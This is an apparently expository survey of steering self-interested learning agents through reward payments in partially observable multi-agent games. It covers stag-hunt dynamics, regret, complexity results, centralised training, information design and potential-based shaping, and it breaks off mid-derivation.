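# Steering self-interested learning agents by changing their rewards in partially observable games

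## The game, the learning agents and the designer

Steering by reward is the problem of getting several self-interested learning agents to adopt a chosen joint behaviour by changing only their rewards. The agents share a world that none of them sees in full, and each learns by trial and error to collect more reward for itself. A designer can add payments to the agents' rewards but cannot give the agents orders or change how the world works, which actions they have or what they observe.

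Economics has older versions of the problem. In a principal-agent game, a leader announces incentives and a follower chooses the best response to them. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this to a leader who makes side payments to a group of independent AI systems and must weigh the result against the cost of the payments. Mechanism design starts from the desired behaviour and looks for rules of the game that produce it. Learning complicates both approaches. When incentives change, learning agents adjust in small steps from their current behaviour rather than jumping to the best response, and they may settle on behaviour the designer did not intend.

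Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, think of the designer as a social planner who subsidises joint ventures or the adoption of a new technology. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) covers both a benevolent policymaker and an attacker who tampers with payoffs to control the players. Other authors call the designer a "mediator", "principal" or "planning agent".

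### The partially observable stochastic game

The usual model of such a world is the partially observable stochastic game (POSG). Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, builds it from the following parts, illustrated here with two hunters in a forest.

- A finite set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$.
- A set of states. A state $s$ is a complete description of the world at one moment, here the position of both hunters and of every animal. A starting distribution $b_0$ gives the probability of each state at the outset.
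- For each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$. All agents act at the same moment, and the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists what each of them did.
- A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$.
- An observation function $Z(o \mid s', a)$, the probability that the agents receive the observations $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ after joint action $a$ has led to $s'$. Agent $i$ gets only its own part, $o_i$. One hunter may find fresh tracks while the other finds nothing.
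- For each agent, a reward function $R_i(s, a)$, which yields a number at every step.
- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value.

Several simpler models are special cases of the POSG. With a single agent, the POSG becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker with incomplete information. If every agent sees the whole state, it becomes a stochastic game, also called a Markov game. If all agents share one reward function, it becomes a Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a team.

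The observation function determines everything an agent finds out during play. This may or may not include the other agents' actions, according to the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and it need not include the agent's own reward. In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) give the example of a thief who steals a wallet and does not look inside immediately. An agent that learns from reward must eventually observe its reward, but it may have to act many times first.

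Since the state is hidden, an agent can base its choices only on its history, the sequence of its own observations and actions so far:

$$h_i^t = (o_i^0, a_i^0, o_i^1, a_i^1, \dots, o_i^t).$$

Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a_i$ after history $h_i$. A joint policy $\pi$ consists of one policy for each agent.

Histories grow with every step, so it would help to compress them. A lone agent can do this without loss by keeping a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. Garrido-Merchán explains why this fails once there are two agents. What happens next then also depends on the other agent's action, which depends on a history the first agent has never seen. The first agent would need a joint belief about the state and the other agent's history, and would also have to account for the other agent's belief about the first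 agent's history. In general, no finite summary is enough. In practice, learning agents keep less than the full history. Many carry what they keep in the memory of a recurrent neural network. Others use only the latest observation, which is how *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) defines its agents' policies.

A joint policy gives each agent an expected total reward,

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

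and the sum of these totals over all agents is the welfare. A joint policy $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

$$J_i(\pi^*) \ge J_i(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i,$$

where $-i$ stands for everyone except $i$. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided that the agents may randomise. Many games have several, and the definition is silent on which of them, if any, a group of learners will reach.

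### A stag hunt

The smallest game that shows the difficulty has one state, one step and two agents. Each agent chooses to hunt a stag or to gather food, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Huang and colleagues, with the row agent's payoff listed first.

| | Other hunts | Other gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Gather | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents hunting is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched to gathering would drop from 5 to 4. Both gathering is another, because a lone hunter would drop from 2 to 0. Welfare is 10 in the first and 4 in the second. Both agents prefer the first, so their interests don't conflict, and the only obstacle is the risk of hunting alone. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) separates two motives for not cooperating. Greed is what an agent gains by exploiting a cooperative partner,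 and fear is what it loses by cooperating with a partner that doesn't. In this game greed is negative ($4 - 5 = -1$) and fear is positive ($2 - 0 = 2$). The better-known prisoner's dilemma has both motives.

How sure must an agent be of its partner before hunting pays? Suppose the partner hunts with probability $q$. Hunting then earns $5q$ on average, and gathering earns $4q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 2q$. Hunting is at least as good when

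$$5q \ge 2 + 2q, \quad \text{that is, when } q \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

An agent is indifferent between hunting and gathering when its partner hunts with probability exactly two thirds. If both agents hunt with that probability, they are in a third equilibrium, which is worth only $10/3$ to each, but the slightest disturbance sends learners away from it. Because the threshold is above one half, gathering is the better reply to a partner who chooses between the two actions by flipping a fair coin. This makes mutual gathering the risk-dominant equilibrium, while mutual hunting is payoff-dominant because it has the higher payoffs.

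Some results on steering represent the same kind of situation as a game tree, also called an extensive-form game. Play starts at the root. Each branch is one agent's action or one random event, and each leaf is a finished play with a total reward for every agent. Information sets represent hidden information. Each one groups the points that the agent about to move cannot tell apart, and the agent's policy must be the same at all of them. Kovařík and colleagues show how to "unroll" a POSG into this form. Every possible course of play becomes a path from the root, and agents who act at the same moment instead move in turn, with the earlier moves hidden from the later movers. Two points are in the same information set exactly when they give the agent the same history. In the tree of the stag hunt, the first agent moves at the root and the second has two decision points, one after "hunt" and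 one after "gather", in a single information set. Any tree in which agents forget nothing and can keep track of time can also be converted into a POSG.

### How the agents learn

A learning agent plays the game, receives rewards and adjusts its policy according to some learning rule, rather than solving the game. Papers on steering often describe this process either by specifying the update itself or by specifying only how well the agent does in the long run.

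The most common explicit update is the policy gradient. The agent's policy depends on a list of adjustable numbers $\theta_i$, such as the weights of a neural network, and after each batch of play the agent shifts them in the direction that raises its own expected reward fastest:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The agent can estimate this direction without knowing the rules of the world, because

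$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[ G_i \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i^t \mid h_i^t) \right],$$

with $G_i$ the total discounted reward of one complete play. In words: play once, and make the actions that the agent took more likely in proportion to how well the play turned out. Averaged over many plays, actions that lead to more reward than the alternatives gain probability. Lu and colleagues call an agent of this kind a naive learner, since its update treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. They are not fixed. They are making the same sort of update at the same time.

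In the stag hunt, let the two agents hunt with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The first agent's expected payoff is $5pq + (1-p)(2+2q)$, and its slope in $p$ is $3q - 2$, which is positive only if $q$ exceeds two thirds. If both agents start below that level, each hunts less, which makes hunting less worthwhile for the other, until both only gather. If both start above it, the same feedback leads them to hunt. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the update. For plain gradient steps on the probabilities, the border between the two outcomes is the line $p + q = 4/3$, and two ninths of all possible starting points, about 22%, lead to hunting. Huang and colleagues use the natural policy gradient, a variant that bends the border into a curve and raises the share to roughly 26%.

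Experiments agree with this analysis. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) ran ordinary policy gradient in a stag hunt from a 21 × 21 grid of starting policies, and 27.0% of them led to the cooperative equilibrium. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) lowered the lone hunter's payoff in stages from −5 to −100 and kept the other payoffs constant (4 for hunting together, 3 for gathering beside a hunter, 1 for gathering together). By the arithmetic above, this raises the threshold from 86% to 99%. In ten runs per setting, proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, rarely found the hunting equilibrium, and it did so less often as the penalty for hunting alone grew.

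Continued experimentation does not reliably lead the agents to hunt together either. Garrido-Merchán analyses a stag hunt with different payoffs in which, as in the game above, hunting earns 1 more than gathering if the partner hunts and 2 less if the partner gathers. The learning rule depends only on these differences, so the results apply to both games. One agent at a time reconsiders its action and usually, but not always, picks the better one. With moderate noise in these choices, the pair spends 85% of its time gathering together and 11.5% hunting together. As the noise shrinks, the share of time spent gathering together approaches 100%. More data or a larger network would not change this, because the agents are responding correctly to the risk that a partner makes a mistake.

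The second description leaves the update open and looks at regret, the gap between what an agent earned over $T$ rounds and what the best single policy would have earned against the same behaviour by the others:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{\pi_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^t) - J_i(\pi_i^t, \pi_{-i}^t) \right].$$

A round is one complete play of the game. Suppose an agent gathers for ten rounds while its partner hunts in eight of them. It earns $8 \times 4 + 2 \times 2 = 36$. Hunting every time would have earned 40, so its regret is 4, or 0.4 per round. A low-regret learner is one whose regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. Algorithms with this property also exist for large game trees. The best known is counterfactual regret minimization, whose total regret grows only with the square root of $T$. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering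 No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, regard low regret as a mild assumption because many different learning rules satisfy it. Huang and colleagues object that it usually requires an agent to process its entire history carefully, whereas people rely heavily on recent experience.

Agents with low regret can still end up in the bad equilibrium. If both agents always gather, neither has any regret, because hunting earns nothing when the partner gathers.

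### What the designer changes

The designer intervenes by adding a payment $F_i$ to each agent's reward, so that

$$R_i(s,a) \quad \text{becomes} \quad R_i(s,a) + F_i(s,a).$$

The designer's payments do not change the transition function, the action sets or the observation function. Baumann and colleagues list the payments among the transition function's inputs but stipulate that the payments do not affect it. The agents learn as before, but from the sum of their original rewards and the payments, so Zhang and colleagues count payments when they measure an agent's regret.

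In the stag hunt, suppose the designer adds 1 to each agent's reward for hunting, whatever the other does. Hunting now earns $5q + 1$, and the threshold falls from two thirds to one third. (A bonus above 2 would make hunting the dominant action, the best choice whatever the partner does.) Agents that both start with a 50% chance of hunting now drift toward hunting instead of gathering. Once both hunt more than two thirds of the time, the designer can withdraw the bonus, and they will keep moving toward always hunting under the original payoffs.

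Papers differ on which payments they allow. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues allow only payments between zero and a cap. Baumann and colleagues also allow fines, and in one variant they require the payments to sum to zero, so the designer only redistributes rewards. In *The Game Changer Problem*, the designer rewrites entries of the payoff matrix instead of making payments, choosing the new values from a fixed list.

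Some limit or price on payments is necessary for the problem to be interesting. As Zhang and colleagues observe, a designer with unlimited money can obtain any behaviour by paying for it. The usual objective therefore has two parts. In the version of Huang and colleagues, the designer chooses payments over $T$ learning steps to maximise

$$\beta \, G(\pi^{T+1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\pi^t, F^t).$$

$C$ is the expected total payment to the agents at step $t$, $G$ is a score for the final joint policy, and $\beta$ sets how much the designer cares about the result relative to the cost. The score can measure how close the agents are to a target, which is a particular joint behaviour that the designer wants. It can also measure welfare, using only the original rewards, because the designer could otherwise raise the score just by handing out money. Zhang and colleagues instead require that play approach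 the target and the average payment shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. They count only money that actually changes hands, so an offer that no agent triggers costs nothing.

Payments enter the cost directly, but they affect $G$ only through what the agents learn. Baumann and colleagues stress this point for welfare, which at any given joint policy is the same whatever the designer pays. A designer that considered only the present would therefore have no reason to pay anything. The designer has to work out how a payment now will change the agents' next updates.

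### Who does not see what

"Partially observable" can refer to three different gaps in knowledge, and studies of steering often contain one without the others.

The agents may not see the state, and the observation function describes what they see instead. This limits what any payment can achieve, because an agent cannot make its action depend on something it has no information about. For example, a bonus for hunting only where the stag is hiding has little effect on a hunter who has found no tracks.

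The agents may not know each other's observations, actions or policies, even when nothing about the world itself is hidden. The stag hunt, for example, has a single state, which everyone knows, and the entire difficulty comes from not knowing what the partner will do.

The designer may have incomplete information about the agents. Baumann and colleagues first assume that the designer knows each agent's policy, then drop this assumption and have it estimate the policies from the actions it observes. In Huang and colleagues' model, the designer observes how the agents' policies change but doesn't know the learning rule that produces these changes. It has only a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. The agents in this model, by contrast, all observe the full state. In other settings, the designer can't observe even the agents' actions and has to infer them from outcomes.

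Zhang and colleagues distinguish two cases within this last gap. Under full feedback, the designer sees each agent's whole strategy after every round, including what the agent would have done in situations that never came up, while under trajectory feedback it sees only what happened. They add that the distinction applies only to the designer, so a designer with full feedback may face agents that learn only from their own results, or the reverse. Suppose the hunters move in turn and the hunt is cancelled if the first one gathers. When that happens, a designer with trajectory feedback can't tell whether the second would have joined in. It can also attach payments only to endings that the pair actually reaches.

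## How reward design differs from central control

Even a designer who knows everything about the agents has less power than a controller who chooses their actions. This is partly because of what the agents want, which payments can change, and partly because of what they can see, which payments normally don't change. Comparing three arrangements separates the effects of these two causes.

Under pooled control, one controller receives every agent's observations and picks every agent's action. The problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose actions are the agents' joint actions. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, points out that pooled control assumes something like fast, free and perfect communication, and that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five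 actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions.

In a Dec-POMDP, each agent acts only on its own history, but all agents share one reward function. Because their interests coincide, the best joint policy can be defined as the one that maximises the total shared reward.

With reward design, the possible joint policies are exactly those of the Dec-POMDP, but each agent adjusts its own policy in its own interest.

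### An example with a hidden state

The world is in state L or state R with equal probability. Agent 1 sees the state and agent 2 does not. The agents act simultaneously. Agent 1 chooses L, R or staying idle, and agent 2 chooses L or R. Output is 1 if both choose the action that matches the state, and 0 otherwise. Each agent's reward is a quarter of the output, minus 0.3 for agent 1 if it chooses L or R. The designer wants output to be high.

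A pooled controller knows the state through agent 1 and makes both agents match it. Expected output is 1.

Separate agents cannot do this, even if they share the designer's goal. Let $q$ be the probability that agent 2 chooses L. It has to be the same in both states, because agent 2 cannot tell them apart. If agent 1 always matches the state, expected output is

$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 (1-q) = \tfrac12,$$

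whatever $q$ is, and any other behaviour by agent 1 can only lower it.

Self-interested agents do even worse. Agent 1 gains at most 0.25 from output and loses 0.3 by acting, so staying idle is its dominant action and output is 0. Half of the total loss therefore comes from agent 2's ignorance and half from agent 1's incentives.

Payments can change only the second half. Suppose the designer pays agent 1 a bonus $F$ whenever output is 1, and agent 2 always chooses L. In state L, acting earns agent 1 $0.25 + F - 0.3$, which is positive once $F$ exceeds 0.05. Agent 1 then acts in state L and idles in state R, and L is agent 2's best reply. This is a Nash equilibrium with expected output 1/2, at an expected cost to the designer of just over 0.025 per play. A larger bonus would not raise output further.

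The small bonus makes this equilibrium possible but does not guarantee it. If agent 2 flips a fair coin, agent 1 succeeds only half the time, and a bonus of 0.06 is too small to make acting worthwhile. While agent 1 does not act, agent 2 earns nothing either way and has no reason to stop flipping. To rule out this outcome with a bonus to agent 1 alone, the designer needs $\tfrac12(0.25 + F) > 0.3$, so $F$ must exceed 0.35. Agent 1 then acts in at least one state whatever agent 2 does, and every equilibrium has expected output 1/2.

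How far separate agents fall short of a central controller depends on the penalty for failing to coordinate. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two rescuers look for a victim behind one of two doors, and each gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. A controller that sees both signals averages 6.0. If the pair loses 2 points for splitting up, separate rescuers should follow their own signals, and they average 5.36. If the penalty is 20 points, following the signals averages −0.4, and their best strategy is to ignore the signals and agree on a fixed door, which averages 0.

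### Why payments cannot replace knowledge

The limit in the L/R example holds in every partially observable game. When agent $i$ has history $h_i$ and considers action $a_i$, the state and the other agents' histories are uncertain to it. Its expected reward at that step, payments included, is

$$\bar R_i(h_i, a_i) = \sum_{s,\,h_{-i}} P(s, h_{-i} \mid h_i) \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i}) \, \big[ R_i(s,a) + F_i(s,a) \big].$$

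The probabilities $P(s, h_{-i} \mid h_i)$ follow from the starting distribution, the transition function, the observation function and the policies in use. The payment appears only in the quantity being averaged. Averaging rewards in this way is a standard step in solving single-agent POMDPs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines the reward of an action under a belief as the expectation of the original reward under that belief.

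Two payment schemes give the agent the same incentives if they pay the same average amount for every history and action. Suppose the designer offers agent 2 a bonus of 10 for matching the state. Each action matches the state half the time, so L and R both earn 5 on average, and the bonus gives agent 2 no reason to prefer either. A learner that plays thousands of times will find the same thing.

The same conclusion follows from the form of a policy. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) notes that in a standard POMDP an agent's action is independent of the current state once its history is given. This is true of every policy, whatever rewards led the agent to it. Payments can change which joint policy the agents adopt, but they do not enlarge the set. For any score that depends only on states and actions,

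$$\text{pooled control} \;\ge\; \text{best separate policies} \;\ge\; \text{anything payments can bring about.}$$

Amato notes that every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy in which no agent randomises. Letting the agents randomise, even with a coin flip they can all see, would therefore not raise the middle term.

Payments can still encourage an agent to gather or reveal information if the game has an action for doing so. For example, if agent 2 moved second and saw what agent 1 had done, the best separate policies would reach output 1, with agent 2 copying agent 1. The bonus of just over 0.05 would be enough to make these policies an equilibrium.

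### When a reward is also an observation

The argument assumes that agents do not see their rewards during play, or that the rewards add no information to their observations. Formal models usually make this assumption. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) leaves the reward out of what the agent sees, on the grounds that an agent that does not know the state cannot know a reward that depends on it. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* makes the reward a function of the observation. But real learning agents often receive their reward at every step, and a reward that depends on a hidden state then gives them information about that state.

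Suppose the L/R example runs for two steps in the same state, with output shared out only at the end. Agent 2 has to guess twice, so expected total output is at most 1. Now suppose the designer can base agent 2's reward on the state, and after the first step gives it 0.01 if the state is L and nothing if it is R, regardless of what anyone did. This reward doesn't favor either action, but it lets agent 2 work out the state before the second step. With agent 1's bonus in place, an equilibrium with expected total output 1.5 becomes possible.

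The agents' original rewards can leak information in the same way. Suppose the agents received their shares of output after the first step, and agent 1 acted only in state L while agent 2 always chose L. Agent 2 could then infer state L from success and state R from failure. Rewards that arrive after play has ended reveal nothing about the next play if a new state is drawn each time, but they do if the state persists. A payment that an agent sees during play effectively changes its observation function, so any analysis of what payments can achieve has to account for that change.

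### The difficulty of finding the best joint policy

Computer scientists measure how hard these problems are by posing them as yes-or-no questions. Given a full description of the world, a number of steps $T$ and a number $K$, is there a policy whose expected total reward over the $T$ steps is at least $K$? For two opposing teams, the question is whether one team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected total reward whatever the other team does.

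| Who decides | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete |
| One agent or pooled controller with incomplete observations (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more separate agents with one shared reward (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete |
| Two opposing teams of at least two agents each (POSG) | NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description. PSPACE contains those it can solve with memory that grows only polynomially. NEXP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$ adds a subroutine that answers any question from the class NP in a single step. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

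*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013 online copy; journal version with Robert Givan, 2002) proves the Dec-POMDP result for plays with fewer steps than the world has states. The proof encodes a puzzle that requires covering a huge square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles fit together. The environment draws two positions on the grid and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its position. The agents lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to one correct tiling. Neither agent knows which position the other has received, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if their policies contain the same complete and correct tiling. Finding a perfect joint policy is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

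Since P and NEXP are known to be different, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP exactly. By Garrido-Merchán's count, even an agent with only two actions and two observations has about two million deterministic policies for three steps and more than $10^{102}$ for five.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007) proved the result for opposing teams in *Competition adds complexity*. The problem is harder because a team's policies must be checked against every possible reply. Their proof concerns a guaranteed gain rather than an equilibrium, and they left open the case of one agent against another. Allen, in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, reaches the same complexity class for two competing teams under one definition of rational competition.

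The designer's problem is as hard as solving a Dec-POMDP. Suppose payments cost nothing and may be negative, and let $R$ be the designer's own score at each step. If the designer pays each agent $F_i = R - R_i$, every agent's total reward equals $R$. The best joint policy is then a Nash equilibrium, because any agent that gained by deviating would push the score above its maximum. No other payments can support an equilibrium with a higher score. Asking whether some payments support an equilibrium with a score of at least $K$ is therefore equivalent to asking whether any joint policy in the Dec-POMDP scores at least $K$.

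It can also be hard to predict how agents will respond to given payments. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties, even for symmetric two-player games. Giving all agents the same reward doesn't ensure a good result either. As in the stag hunt, they can settle in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one, and Garrido-Merchán shows that the gap between the equilibrium they reach and the best joint policy can be arbitrarily large.

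These are worst-case results about exact solutions, and some restrictions make the problem easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that planning becomes NP-complete if the agents' observations together determine the state and only the shared reward connects the agents, meaning that each agent's part of the world changes and generates observations independently of the others. Goldsmith and Mundhenk obtain NP-completeness for cooperating agents that react only to their latest observation, but Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than ones that use the whole history. A designer can also avoid searching for the best joint policy by starting from a target that is known to be good enough.

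### Centralised training requires control of the learners

The most common way to train cooperative agents today is centralised training with decentralised execution. The algorithm may use any information about the whole system during training, but each trained agent acts only on its own history. Amato says the approach has no formal definition, and treats any use of information or coordination that will be unavailable when the agents act as centralised training. Such information includes the hidden state and the other agents' policies.

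Many of these methods rely on a critic, a neural network that estimates how much team reward will follow. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic may compute $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ from the state and every agent's actions, while agent $i$'s policy uses only its own observation. In a simple version, the trainer replaces the agent's own total reward $G_i$ in the policy-gradient update with the critic's estimate. The agent then makes an action more likely if it was good for the team in the true state, even though the agent could not see that state. The trainer discards the critic before the agents go into use. Another family of methods gives each agent its own value estimates and trains these estimates together so that, when combined, they predict the team's reward.

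In the L/R example, centralised training can reach 1/2 by teaching agent 2 always to choose L and agent 1 to act when the state is L. It cannot reach 1, because agent 2 does not observe the state after training, although the critic had access to it during training. The results are the same as in the Dec-POMDP arrangement.

Self-interest is not an obstacle here, but only because the trainer decides what each agent learns from. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the trainer writes the update rule, combines the agents' experience and usually runs everything in a simulator. A designer who can only make payments can do none of this. If agent 1 belongs to someone else and learns from its own reward, it will learn to stay idle, even if a critic would assign a high value to its help. Amato notes that agents have to learn separately when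 there is no central training phase. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) adds that the central infrastructure may be infeasible in fully distributed settings or where privacy matters.

Agents trained together also settle on arbitrary conventions. Garrido-Merchán describes two agents that score 1 if they send the same symbol. One training run may settle on always sending 0 and another on always sending 1. Each pair scores perfectly, but an agent from the first run paired with one from the second scores nothing. A designer whose agents come from different sources may face such mismatched conventions from the start.

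Some central control methods also use reward design. They give each agent in a team a private reward derived from the common goal, and the designer also controls the training.

### Changing what agents know

In information design, the designer changes what the agents know and leaves their rewards alone. *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (Zhang and Zhu, 2021) contrasts this with mechanism design, which changes the rules and rewards and takes the information as given.

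In the L/R example, suppose the designer knows the state and tells agent 2. This alone achieves nothing, because agent 1 still loses at least 0.05 by acting. If the designer gives agent 1 the bonus but tells agent 2 nothing, output can reach 1/2. If the designer does both, agent 2 matches the state, agent 1 finds it worthwhile to act every time, and output can reach 1.

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that a message influences a self-interested agent only if the agent gains by taking it into account, whereas a payment enters the learner's reward directly. Even so, a designer can change what an agent does by choosing what information to reveal. In a standard example that Garrido-Merchán works through, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor wants convictions. The judge convicts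 no one without any information and 30% of defendants with full information. Suppose the prosecutor commits in advance to an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the defendants reported guilty are then actually guilty, so the judge convicts everyone reported guilty, or 60% of all defendants. This happens even though the judge's preferences are unchanged and the judge interprets every report correctly.

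The prosecutor's commitment is essential. Without it, how much agents can credibly communicate depends on how far their interests diverge. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and prefers an action that is higher by $b$ than the one the receiver prefers. The sender can make at most $N$ distinguishable statements, where $N$ is the largest whole number with $2bN(N-1) < 1$. That gives three statements for $b = 0.05$, two for $b = 0.1$ and only one, which conveys nothing, for $b = 0.25$. Payments that bring the agents' interests closer therefore also let them tell each other more.

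Recent work extends information design from single decisions to games that unfold over time. Zhang and Zhu let each agent choose among several sources of signals, only one of which the designer controls, so the designer must first make its own signal worth choosing. They find that the designer cannot achieve every goal this way. In *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems* (Sun and Nayyar, 2025), the designer sends private messages at every step and wants the agents to respond by following prescribed rules. Following the rules must be in each agent's interest at every step and for every possible public history, not just on average at the outset. Under certain assumptions about who knows what, Sun and Nayyar compute suitable messages by working backwards from the last step and solving a series of linear programs, which are optimisation problems that computers handle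 well. If the agents care only about their immediate reward, these messages are the best the designer can send. If the agents look ahead, they will still follow the rules, but other messages might serve the designer better.

A designer can help even without private information. In *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (Sun and Nayyar, 2026), everyone sees the state and the whole past, and the designer privately recommends an action to each agent. The recommendations are useful because they are correlated, so each agent's recommendation is a clue to what the other agent will do. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Without recommendations, the best equilibrium has a welfare (the drivers' total expected payoff) of about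 9.33. Suppose the designer instead tells both drivers to swerve half of the time, and the rest of the time tells one, picked with equal probability, to swerve and the other to go straight. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will swerve with probability 2/3. Swerving and going straight then both earn an expected 14/3, so the driver has no reason to disobey, and welfare rises to 10.5.

Sun and Nayyar turn the same test into a constraint for every state $x$. Let $g(m_1, m_2 \mid x)$ be the probability of recommending actions $m_1$ and $m_2$. For agent 1, every recommendation $m_1$ and every alternative $u$ must satisfy

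$$\sum_{m_2} g(m_1, m_2 \mid x) \, \big[ Q_1(x, m_1, m_2) - Q_1(x, u, m_2) \big] \ge 0,$$

where $Q_1$ is agent 1's reward now plus what it expects later, and the same must hold for agent 2. Once the later steps are settled, $Q_1$ is a known number and the constraint is linear in $g$, so linear programs apply again.

Both of Sun and Nayyar's papers assume a known model and agents that reason correctly about it. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) studies learning agents instead. At the start of each episode, a sender chooses how often to signal honestly rather than recommend the action it would like the receiver to take, while the receiver learns how to use the advice. Designers can also combine recommendations with payments, as some methods for steering low-regret learners do.

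### Intervening on a single agent

A designer may not need to influence every agent. In the stag hunt, if a large enough bonus makes hunting the stag the dominant strategy for one agent, the other does better by hunting it too and needs no bonus.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether guiding one agent can direct a whole team. They drew the agents' decisions as a graph, with an arrow from one decision to another if the best choice at the second depends on the policy at the first. When two agents must coordinate without guidance, arrows run in both directions between their decisions, so neither can settle its policy before the other. Guiding one agent can remove this loop, because the others can then adapt to that agent.

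In the experiments, all agents share a team reward, and one chosen agent also receives a reward for a second goal that does not conflict with the team's. This agent has an additional network, which turns its observations and a measure of the second goal into an extra input for its value estimates. Liu and colleagues tried the method in a navigation task and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In Hanabi, the second goal was to follow a convention that human players use.

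The guided teams adopted the convention, while teams without guidance largely did not. Teams of independently learning agents with one guided member did about as well on the main task as centrally trained teams, and sometimes better. Guiding all the agents gave similar results on the main task but often failed to achieve the second goal. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of giving several agents compatible goals at once.

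The most relevant comparison for a designer who can only change rewards gave the chosen agent the extra reward without the additional network. The reward alone was enough to achieve the second goal, but these teams did notably worse on the main task, so part of the full method's success comes from access to the agent's internals. The agents shared a team reward from the start, so the experiments do not test whether one guided agent can steer others whose interests conflict with the designer's. The method also requires the designer to know how the agents' decisions depend on one another, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to establish in realistic settings.

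## Which behaviour a change of rewards can make stable

Payments can change which joint policies are Nash equilibria, but they cannot give the agents new policies. The designer wants the target to be an equilibrium because self-interested learners tend to leave any target at which one of them could earn more by doing something else. However, one family of payments leaves the equilibria of every game unchanged, no matter how large the payments are.

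### Payments that leave every equilibrium in place

Suppose the designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi_i(s)$ for agent $i$, called a potential. Whenever the world moves from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives

$$F_i(s, s') = \gamma \Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 to help a single agent learn faster. The added reward can be negative. For example, if the potential rises as the hunters get closer to the stag, they gain reward for approaching it and lose reward for moving away.

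Over $T$ steps, the discounted payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_i(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ \gamma^{t+1} \Phi_i(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t \Phi_i(s_t) \right] = \gamma^T \Phi_i(s_T) - \Phi_i(s_0).$$

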